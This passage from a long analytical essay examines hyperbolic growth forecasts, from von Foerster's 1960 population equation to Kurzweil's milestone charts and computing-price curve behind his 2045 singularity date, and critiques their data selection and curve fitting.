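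Other observers would have made much less accurate predictions. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) describes an essay in Science by the economist Javier Birchenall, in which someone in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) fitted a slightly different curve to modern estimates for 10,000 BCE to 1700, and it reaches infinity in 3130. If he is right, Elizabeth I could not have predicted 2026 from the data of her time, because the growth that leads to that date began about a century after her death.

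The authors also argued that they were extending their evidence by only 4%, since 1958 is so close to 2026 on a two-thousand-year timeline. But the extension is enormous when measured in population doublings. Their formula gives fewer than five doublings between year 0 and 1958, and infinitely many between 1958 and 2026.

### Ahead of schedule, with growth already slowing

The paper drew immediate attention. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern, describes coverage in Time, The New York Times and a series of *Pogo* comic strips. Mathematicians and demographers wrote to Science calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors defended it vigorously. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation, usually without questioning it. In 1963, a witness from the chemical industry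 cited it before a Canadian parliamentary committee.

One criticism, reported in IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), was that human populations can grow only so fast. Simple arithmetic supports this. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if each had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate at the end of 2022. By January 2026, it implies that the population would double in a little over five months, which is shorter than a pregnancy.

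This rules out the blow-up, but the authors had said only that population would approach infinity if it went on growing as before. They used the result to mock both sides of the argument about overpopulation. They thought the optimists were right about food, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations. But if it kept up for three more, they wrote, our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, but "will be squeezed to death." By their formula, everyone would still have a square metre of land until about eleven hours before population reached infinity. The authors wanted society to keep population steady with a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population. This would have meant halving the birth rate of the time, to slightly more than two children per family.

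The paper was right if read as a warning that growth had to change before 2026, though it gave no reason to expect the change in any particular decade. The change came almost at once. According to IBTimes UK, the world population growth rate peaked in 1963, at about 2.3% a year, and then declined.

For the next thirty years, however, the formula appeared to hold up. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later articles in Science, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and Umpleby's 1987 report that world population was "Still Ahead of Schedule". World population reached five billion that year, while the formula gives 4.7 billion. Nautilus quotes Birchenall's finding that hyperbolic growth consistently predicted population better than conventional projections, which kept underestimating it in the 1960s and 1970s. MacEachern writes that population began to fall behind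 the formula around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that it was still ahead in 1994. Both accounts can be right if population fell below the formula's figure at about that time, because the result would then depend on the population estimate and the month used.

The population could be ahead of schedule while the forecast was failing, because the checks compared its size with the curve, not its growth rate. The formula requires growth of only 1.55% a year in 1963 and doesn't reach 2.3% until late 1983. Real growth in the 1960s was faster than that, so the population built up a lead that took decades to lose. But the paper's hypothesis was that the growth rate rises with the population, and by 1987 the rate had been falling for 24 years while the population kept rising. Cohen's verdict was that the paper's picture was right at the very moment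 when it stopped being right, as quoted in the Slovenian news article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

MacEachern puts the global birth rate today at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Couples reached the authors' target without a peoplo-stat, as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and families moved to cities. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer than they did in 1960. On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people.

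### Fitting the curve again with later data

Yakovenko's study is the most thorough test of the equation on modern data, covering 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, roughly tripling every three thousand years. Growth was then somewhat faster than exponential until about 1700, when it switched to a much steeper hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. He therefore confirms that growth was hyperbolic and led to a date near 2026, but only for three centuries, whereas von Foerster and his colleagues had applied a single curve to two millennia.

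The 1960 paper used a log-log plot, which requires choosing a blow-up date in advance. Yakovenko cites a 2001 study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A twenty-year change in the date can therefore be offset by a modest change in the exponent. Yakovenko instead plots one divided by the population. If growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 1, this number falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the blow-up date, so no one has to choose the date first, and departures from the line are easy to see.

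On his plot, the points bend away from the line after 2000. To follow them, he replaces the time left, t* − t, with

√((t* − t)² + τ²)

where τ (tau) is 32 years. Far from 2030, τ hardly matters and the curve is still a hyperbola. Close to 2030, τ stops the expression from reaching zero, so the population peaks instead of blowing up. He predicts a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

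The peak comes from Yakovenko's choice of formula. The square root has the same value 20 years before 2030 as 20 years after, so any population that follows it must fall at the same rate as it rose. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had removed the infinity another way, with a curve that levels off and never falls. Yakovenko rejects that curve because it rises fastest at the blow-up date, whereas the number of people added each year had already peaked by about 2000. That is a fair objection to Kapitza's curve, but it doesn't show that population will fall the way it rose.

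His own curve has a similar problem. Its growth rate peaks around 1998 at about 1.6% a year, but the real growth rate peaked some 35 years earlier at about 2.3%. Without the correction, his hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people in 2000, over two billion too many, so hyperbolic growth must have ended well before he thinks the data depart from the hyperbola.

Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, examined the growth rate directly. For a hyperbola, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero at the blow-up date. They found such a line from about 1680 to 1966, which would reach zero in 2026 if extended. After 1966 the values move away from zero. They smoothed their 206 data points before calculating growth rates, so the fine detail for early centuries is not very reliable, but the change in the 1960s agrees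 with the demographic record.

The United Nations expects population to peak much later than Yakovenko does, at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. He replies that the UN has been lowering its forecasts and moving the peak closer, that his date is roughly compatible with its low scenarios, and that a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings. The decline he predicts is harder to defend than the date of the peak. A fall from 8.23 to 5.82 billion in 32 years would require about 75 million more deaths than births in an average year. About 60 million people die each year, so births would have to nearly cease or deaths rise steeply. The population reported in late 2026, 8.3 billion, is already slightly above his maximum, though he used World Bank data, which run a little lower than the UN's. The UN's projection is far more plausible, even if its peak proves some years too late.

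### The loop that broke

Von Foerster and his colleagues gave little detail about how more people lead to faster growth. Yakovenko writes the process as two equations, in which F stands for whatever helps people survive and multiply, such as knowledge, tools and infrastructure. The growth rate of the population is proportional to F, and the growth rate of F is proportional to the population. Each speeds up the other, and both reach infinity at a finite date. The economist Michael Kremer had earlier built a similar loop into a model of long-run growth.

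The loop depends on people improving technology and on better technology making the population grow faster. The second step failed in the twentieth century. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev, quoted in News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026*, explains that the rapid growth of recent centuries came mainly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children died, further declines in mortality could add little growth. Parents also began to have fewer children than they could afford to feed. Technology kept improving, but the benefits went into higher incomes instead of larger families.

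Some writers on AI think this also explains why economic growth stopped accelerating, and that AI could make it accelerate again. For most of history, a better harvest fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. In an industrial economy, extra wealth buys trucks and power stations, which raise output but don't invent anything. If AI systems can do research, extra wealth can again produce more researchers, and human reproduction would no longer limit their number. The AI systems would improve technology, which would raise output and pay for more AI systems.

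This is a good account of what has been missing since the 1960s, but it does not show that AI will supply it. AI systems would have to be cheap enough, and chips and electricity plentiful enough, to run ever more of them. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues, by contrast, propose the population curve as a model for the growth of AI and expect AI to avoid a singularity, as population did, but they fit no data on AI. Growth accelerated so strongly in the 1960 equation because k was close to 1. That value came from estimates of human population, and there is no reason to expect a loop that runs through AI systems to have the same one.

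## Kurzweil's chart of ever closer milestones

Kurzweil wanted to show that change itself has been speeding up since life began. Von Foerster and his colleagues could fit their equation to estimates of world population, but change has no obvious unit, so in *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil used the time between major events. He put the resulting chart, "Countdown to Singularity", near the start of the book.

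### How Kurzweil built the chart

Kurzweil's chart plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. Each is a dot whose horizontal position shows how many years ago it occurred and whose height shows how many years passed before the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic, so billions of years and single decades fit on one page.

For one version, Kurzweil used a list by Theodore Modis, who counts back from the year 2000. These are some of its entries:

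| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 57% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance and printing press | 539 | 316 | 59% |
| Radio, cars and aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

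The dots lie close to a straight line because each gap is a similar share of the milestone's age. The line falls from long gaps in the distant past to short gaps in recent times.

Kurzweil published several versions of this chart. Korotayev could not find the source of the events in the first version (*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, 2018). Another version combines fifteen lists that Modis had collected, which should make the result depend less on one person's taste.

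### Fifteen lists and 302 milestones

Modis acknowledges weaknesses in his data. Only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate, sent him a list without dates, so Modis filled them in. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the twelve independent lists heavily biased both of these lists. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Only one list with dates, Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", ran from the Big Bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others came from specialists who covered their own periods.

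The lists contained 302 milestones. Modis counted them in time intervals that get wider further back, looked for clusters, and generally averaged the dates within each cluster. This gave him 28 "canonical" milestones. Averaging changed the dates of some familiar events. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, but it appears on his list at 55 million, in a cluster with the first primates.

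The method also helps produce the pattern. When the intervals are hundreds of millions of years wide in the distant past and only decades wide near the present, the clusters tend to be far apart early and close together later, even if events happened at a steady pace.

Modis then assumed that all the milestones were about equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Together, the assumption and the definition imply that the change is roughly a constant divided by that time. He did not separately measure how much the world changed after the invention of writing, for example.

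### A straight line without any acceleration

Imagine a world in which something memorable has happened every ten years for the past 100,000 years, with no acceleration at all. A chronicler has room for five events and wants to cover the whole period, but remembers recent events in more detail. She chooses these:

| Years ago | Years to the next event on the list | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
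| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 10 | none yet | |

On Kurzweil's axes, these four gaps form a perfectly straight line. If she extends it, the gaps shrink to nine years, then eleven months, then about a month, and reach zero today. A chronicler in 1500 with the same habits would choose events from the years 500, 1400 and 1490 as her last three and draw the same line, ending in 1500.

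The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) proves in general that if each event is a fixed number of times older than the next, the gap between them is a fixed share of the older event's age. The post argues that people make lists this way to include recent events that readers care about. Someone writing in 1600 would have found as many earth-shattering events in the previous century as we find between 1900 and 2000, but a writer today would probably reduce that earlier century to "the Reformation".

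The events don't even have to be evenly spread. The gap after a milestone can't be longer than the milestone's age, because the next milestone has already happened. Modis's 28 milestones run from 15.5 billion years ago to five years ago, so each is on average about 2.2 times as old as the next. A typical gap is therefore slightly more than half the milestone's age. The actual gaps range from about 35% to 90% of the age, but this scatter is hard to see on a chart that covers more than eight powers of ten.

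In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber writes that a historian in 1525 might have picked out printing in the West (around 1444), the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540. Schmidhuber's own list converged around 2040. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), he suggests that people and history books may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. He writes that this might explain why there has never been a shortage of prophets predicting that the end is near.

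Modis had the same doubt about his own data. When someone told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years would know what Facebook or the internet was. He concluded that fading memory would be enough to explain the whole pattern. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) recalls that the editor of his 2012 chapter objected vehemently to this passage. He repeats it there but adds that people recognised the importance of some recent milestones well before they arrived. That is some evidence against hindsight in those cases, but it doesn't show how many comparable events from earlier centuries are missing from the list.

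### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil's reply

In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that human-level AI was coming, but he thought the chart was misleading. In *The Singularity* (2005), a post for the Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart, and that the singularity should be imminent instead of forty years away.

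In his essay, Kelly built on Drum's extension by imagining Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, finding a singularity due in 1800. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later with a note calling the technological singularity "an ongoing illusion".

The example works only if Franklin makes his own list. If he had used Modis's milestones up to the Industrial Revolution, the last four gaps would be 2,470, 997, 901 and 316 years. A straight line fitted to these gaps by date reaches zero around 2115, not 1800, though four gaps are too few for a forecast. To get 1800, Franklin would have to add more events from his own century, as he very likely would have done. The illusion comes from choosing a new list of events in each period. Kelly's argument about the shape of the curve doesn't establish the illusion.

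Kurzweil told Drum by email that a log-log plot cannot extend into the future because of its time axis. In his reply to Kelly, he called the extension "utterly invalid" and said that a trend can be extended only if time is on a linear scale and the technology can keep improving without hitting a ceiling. He wrote that the milestone charts were meant only to show past acceleration. His date of 2045 is based on trends in computing.

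He is right that nobody should extend the line. The horizontal axis counts back from the present, so it can't show future dates, and if the gap between milestones is always a fixed share of their age, it must shrink to zero at the present. Drum's weekly inventions therefore don't refute Kurzweil's forecast. But the reply doesn't address how the events were selected, which affects the past acceleration that the chart was supposed to show.

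### What the chart can still show

The milestones on Modis's list do get closer together, whatever axes one uses. Population growth is an independent reason to expect this in human history, because a larger population contains more people who might invent something. The blogger who wrote the 2006 post had earlier argued that population growth could account for the speed-up of the last two thousand years. Korotayev reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin in which the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one major revolution and the next. On the list Fomin used, each gap is about 2.7 times shorter than the last, so the two factors roughly agree.

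That makes real acceleration plausible for the human part of the chart, but it has no bearing on earlier milestones such as the first flowering plants or the first mammals. Even for the human part, we can't infer from the milestones how strong the acceleration was, because selection alone can produce the same line. A fair test would set a standard of importance in advance and apply it equally to the Bronze Age and the twentieth century, which Modis's list doesn't do. The chart is therefore compatible with both rapid acceleration and a steady pace, and it offers no independent support for a date.

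### Panov, Korotayev and two nearly identical formulas

The physicist Alexander Panov worked in Moscow at about the same time as Modis in Geneva, and neither knew of the other's project. Panov's list has twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc. He plotted the rate of milestones instead of the gaps between them. A gap of 50 years, for example, is a rate of 0.02 milestones a year.

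Andrey Korotayev works in Big History, which studies the past from the Big Bang to the present as a single story. He applied Panov's method to both lists and found that hyperbolas fitted them best:

- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential fits much worse. Both formulas have a singularity in the strict sense, because the rate of milestones becomes infinite in 2029 or 2027.

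Korotayev at first had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones, but he changed his mind because the results agreed so closely. Modis and Panov had used no sources in common, and only one entry had roughly the same name and date on both lists. Yet both formulas had an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit, and both gave dates close to 2026.87, the date given by the population equation. He concluded that simple laws have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years.

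The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first formula means that each gap is about 49% of the time left until 2029 (1/2.054 is 0.49), and the second means that each gap is 53% of the time left until 2027. These are the same straight lines as before, measured from a slightly later date. The high R² isn't evidence for a later date either. If the ages on Modis's list are measured from 2000, R² is still about 0.999, because the scatter is tiny compared with a range of eight powers of ten.

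Only the most recent milestones affect the date. Moving the end of the curve from 2000 to 2029 adds 58% to the time left for a milestone in 1950, but only 0.6% for the invention of the wheel and practically nothing for anything older than that. Modis and Panov used different books, but both were looking back from around the year 2000. Different methods have produced a wide range of dates from their lists:

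| List | Who fitted it | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Modis, exponential fit | about 2022 |
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |

Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change per milestone, which roughly doubled from one milestone to the next. Plotted against calendar time, this becomes a hyperbola, because the milestones also get closer together. The fit predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone, and he preferred an S-curve that put the next milestone in 2033.

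The last row for each list comes from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025). The paper counts the ages on Modis's list back from 2020 instead of 2000, which makes every milestone twenty years too recent. Correcting this moves the paper's date from 2058 to about 2038.

The search for such dates is older than any of these lists. Korotayev mentions that the historian Henry Adams calculated two in 1909. One was 1921 and the other was 2025, which is close to the modern results.

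Korotayev takes the date of around 2029 as a sign that technological acceleration must give way to a slowdown, rather than continue without limit. He thinks the slowdown began decades ago, as it did with population growth. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article on Big History, also predicts that the trend will break. But Bellina and colleagues object that such models leave out anything that would slow growth, such as scarce resources, so the dates at which they predict infinite growth are practically no help in predicting when a slowdown will come. Their objection seems right, and it applies equally to the population equation.

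### A model in which milestones combine

Bellina and colleagues wanted a mechanism that would produce these hyperbolas. They started from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. A set of M things has 2^M − 1 possible combinations, counting each thing on its own as a combination. The model makes larger combinations less likely to succeed, by giving a combination of i things the weight α^i, where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up the weights of all the combinations gives

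(1 + α)^M − 1

For large M, each new milestone therefore multiplies the rate at which further milestones arrive by 1 + α. The fitted values of α are 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's. With α at 0.67, each gap between milestones is 60% as long as the one before, so infinitely many gaps fit into a finite time. In the growth equation, φ is 2 and the rate of milestones is the quantity that becomes infinite in a finite time.

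The model shows how a hyperbola could arise if history worked this way, but it is not evidence that history does, because the fit uses the same lists, with the same selection problem. The authors also say they know of no specific mechanism behind these transitions, so they let any combination count. It is hard to see what combining the Cambrian explosion with the formation of the Milky Way would mean.

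More importantly, they found that the blow-up appears when the model treats time as continuous, so that the rate rises at every instant. In a discrete version, which recalculates the rate only at intervals, such as once a year, each step adds a finite amount, so the total is still finite after any finite number of steps.

The hyperbola from earlier, 40/(2040 − year), shows how much difference this makes. It equals 40 in 2039 and reaches infinity a year later. If the same growth equation starts at 40 but updates only once a year, the next five values are 80, 240, 1,680, 72,240 and about 130 million. The values still grow extraordinarily fast but stay finite, so the discrete version rules out only the strict singularity, not the loose one. Ord found much the same for AI systems that need a minimum time for each round of improvement.

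Bellina and colleagues also use a discrete calculation to forecast new milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because the second date is later than their blow-up date of 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity doesn't apply to the discrete model. But their calculation steps from one milestone to the next, and each gap is about two-thirds of the previous one. Continuing it gives further gaps of roughly 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many milestones by about 2103. So the discrete model still blows up, but 45 years later. It would avoid this only if its steps had a minimum length.

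The same paper includes the number of US patents, which grew rapidly until about 1860 and has grown roughly exponentially since then, with no date at which it would become infinite. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since their number also depends on the law and on how companies use it. But patent offices count them as they are granted, so the record doesn't depend on which great events people remember, and it includes the uneventful years of the nineteenth century.

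## A century of computing power and the date 2045

Kurzweil bases his dates on a curve of how much computing a dollar buys. Each point on the curve represents a machine with a known speed and price.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) set out the theory behind the curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. Biological and technological evolution both use the methods from one stage to create the next, so their rate of progress rises exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the growth rate itself starts to rise. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new one then takes over and exponential growth continues.

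His main evidence was a set of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each, he plotted the number of instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. The machines belong to five hardware paradigms: mechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The points curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.

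Moore's law describes only the last of the five paradigms. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional chips to continue the trend. His claim is therefore broader than Moore's law, although the economist John Quiggin treats that law as the key to the whole case in his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, republished as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026).

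The same essay makes the much larger claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. The data on computers don't support this claim because they show only the price of computing.

### From a price to two dates

Kurzweil turned the curve into a forecast in an appendix to his book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). His formula is

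S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The doubling time in this formula shrinks from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

He then estimated that a computer needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second to reproduce what all the regions of a brain do. Ten billion brains would need 10²⁶. Setting S against these figures gives his hardware dates:

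| What the money buys | Year |
|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 |

The appendix puts world spending on computing at about $1 trillion a year, or a billion times $1,000. In 2049, when $1,000 would buy the computing power of humanity, a year's spending would buy a billion times that much. This resembles the forecast quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), in which people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with their machines. If spending stayed at $1 trillion, the formula would give only 24 million times humanity's computing power in 2045, but Kurzweil also expected spending to grow.

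On the curve, computing gets cheaper in 2045 at nearly the same rate as in the years just before and after. Kurzweil got the date by picking a level of computing power at which he expected machine intelligence to far exceed ours, and a different level would have given a different date.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is six years later than his date for affordable hardware. A machine as fast as a brain still needs software, and he expected much of it to come from studying how the brain works. No one can predict from the price of computing when that research will succeed, so the 2029 date depends on a separate judgement. Today's leading AI systems instead learned mostly from huge quantities of text, so the date could turn out right for a reason he did not give.

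The hardware dates depend little on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Kurzweil calculates that simulating every connection between neurons in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more, but his formula reaches that level in 2031, only eight years later. The doubling time matters far more. Matching all human brains takes ten billion times the computing power of one brain, or about 33 doublings. In his formula, these take 26 years, from 2023 to 2049. With a constant doubling time of one year, they would take until 2056, and with two years, until 2089.

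### What he has said since 2024

*The Singularity Is Nearer*, published in June 2024, keeps both dates, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that AI would probably pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, before 2029. He saw no reason to change that prediction and was also "sticking with" 2045. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying on a podcast that he expected systems that "remind us of AGI" to appear earlier, but not to convince everyone.

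The predicted gain has changed more than the 2045 date. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports an interview in which he predicted a millionfold gain instead of the earlier billionfold one. By his formula, a target a thousand times smaller should arrive about seven years sooner, so it seems best to read both figures as illustrations.

His description of the curve has changed too. In 2001 he stressed that the line bent upward, but in the radio interview he called it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", with the same exponential gain every year for 81 years. His estimate for 2049 relied on the bend, which made doubling times ever shorter. If the line is straight, that estimate is far too early.

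### Nothing infinite

Kurzweil rejects the strict singularity explicitly. His model starts with knowledge of how to build computers, W. Computing power is proportional to W, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

W′ = c·W

This is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds the resources that people devote to computing, N, which grow exponentially themselves:

W′ = c·N·W

The growth rate of knowledge now rises with N, and the result is a double exponential, which is still finite.

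The appendix also considers W′ = W^a with a above 1, which has a blow-up date. Kurzweil rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data match a double exponential. Yet he also writes that innovations usually multiply one another's effects, and that making computing power merely proportional to knowledge is conservative. His equations lack a blow-up date only because he chose that assumption, and they would have one if computing power rose even slightly faster than in proportion to knowledge.

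Critics sometimes attribute infinite growth to Kurzweil. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, a historian's appendix to a book, takes him to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then again in seven, and that the interval keeps halving. After about 27 years, a doubling takes eight hours. The appendix calls this absurd and blames exponential growth, but growth is hyperbolic when its doubling time keeps halving. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil wrote in 2001, then successive blocks of progress that would each take twenty years at the rate of 2000 take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The first two are close to fourteen and seven, but the rest shrink more and more slowly, and an infinite number of them would take forever.

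### Six long series with shrinking doubling times

Kurzweil had judged the bend in his curve by eye and by fitting a formula. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested for such a bend statistically. They used six series that Koh and Magee had compiled on data storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each measured in absolute terms and relative to cost. The absolute measure for storage was capacity per unit of volume. Five of the six series went back to the nineteenth century. In each series they kept only the technologies that outperformed everything before them.

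They then fitted a family of curves whose shape is set by a parameter, λ (lambda). These curves follow the growth equation X′ = g·X^φ, where φ = 1 − λ. If λ is zero, growth is exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at a blow-up date. To make a false positive less likely, they also accounted for the fact that a technology ahead of the trend is likely to be followed by others that are also ahead of it. In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant.

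So plain exponential growth doesn't fit the data, and Kurzweil was right in 2001 that doubling times had been getting shorter. But the test doesn't establish his formula. Nagy and colleagues compared a hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, using a score that penalises extra constants. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. All the differences were too small to show which curve fits best.

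The three curves nearly coincide over the past but diverge widely in the future. The hyperbola becomes infinite, though the margins of error on its dates were too wide for the dates to be meaningful. The double exponential keeps accelerating without end. The joined exponentials accelerate once, perhaps around the Second World War, as the economist William Nordhaus had concluded from his own data on computers, and have a constant doubling time after that. Kurzweil's date of 2049 depends on the acceleration continuing, and we can't tell from the data whether it will.

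### Modis and the hidden ceiling

Modis objects that all natural growth follows an S-curve, like the fruit flies in their milk bottle. The yearly gain is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room still left, which gives:

X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway there, and α sets the steepness. Early on there is so much room left that the limit hardly matters. The table follows an exponential and two S-curves that all start at 1 with practically the same growth rate:

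| Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 91 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 909 | 5,000 |

When the exponential reaches 10, the lower S-curve is only 1% below it, and no historical record of computer prices is accurate enough to reveal that difference. Even at 100, the gap is only 9%. By the time the gap is obvious, the S-curve has completed a large part of its growth. Modis found a real example in American oil production. For 92 years, from 1859 to 1951, an exponential fitted the cumulative total about as well as an S-curve did, and the two diverged only after that.

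He also tries to estimate how much growth is left. In his view, a process that has begun to transform society must already have reached about a tenth of its ceiling, because anything smaller is as vulnerable as a seedling. For example, he puts oil, Moore's law and world population at 7 to 13% of their ceilings when they became important. That would leave at most a fourteenfold increase, far too little for a singularity.

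This step is much weaker. The rule about a tenth comes from a handful of cases, and for Moore's law he assumed the ceiling, supposing that growth would end by the late 2020s after at most three more doublings. His earlier forecasts put ceilings too low. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. Today more than nine in ten Americans and about two-thirds of the world's people are online. He had allowed for a new wave of growth after a lull of about a decade, but a ceiling that lasts only until the next wave is of little use in forecasting. If we can't work out from early data where a ceiling is, we can't use those data to show that it is close.

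### Stacked S-curves

Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but argues that a new curve begins as the old one flattens, so the total keeps rising exponentially. Modis answers that the total also follows an S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but in both cases the total levelled off.

Those examples have obvious outer limits, since there are only so many stable elements and places to lay track. Kurzweil accepts that computing has one too, but puts it far above the level he thinks a singularity requires. The dispute is therefore about how high computing's outer limit is, which neither side can determine from the curve.

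Successive S-curves produce exponential growth only if each new paradigm arrives on schedule and multiplies performance by at least as much as the last. If each paradigm lasts twenty years and multiplies performance by 1,000, performance grows about tenfold every seven years for as long as new paradigms keep coming. If the next three instead multiply it by 1,000, 100 and 10, and nothing follows, performance rises a millionfold in total and then stops growing. Someone living through the first of those three could not tell which of these two cases they were in. Kurzweil's five paradigms include only four transitions, which is a small sample from which to infer a law.

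Processor clock speeds stopped rising exponentially in 2004 because of physical limits. But the number of transistors per chip kept growing, as Luke Muehlhauser and Rieber point out in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and the amount of computation per dollar kept rising exponentially, as one would expect from Kurzweil's reply.

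Progress in memory, by contrast, slowed. The capacity of DRAM chips, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Hard-drive prices had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat. Outside computing, progress in some technologies has stopped and nobody has revived it. The speed record for jet aircraft, for example, dates from 1976.

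The shift to a sixth paradigm is also late. Kurzweil dates the transistor to around 1947 and the integrated circuit to around 1958, and he wrote in 2001 that paradigm shifts now take only a few years. Nearly seventy years after its invention, the integrated circuit has no successor, although manufacturers now stack some chips in layers.

### The price of staying on the curve

Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly, typically by 2.5% for each year ahead. If the error starts at zero, a forecast four times as far ahead has sixteen times the logarithmic error. If a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by 10%, a forty-year forecast, such as Kurzweil's from 2005 to 2045, would typically be wrong by a factor of 4.6.

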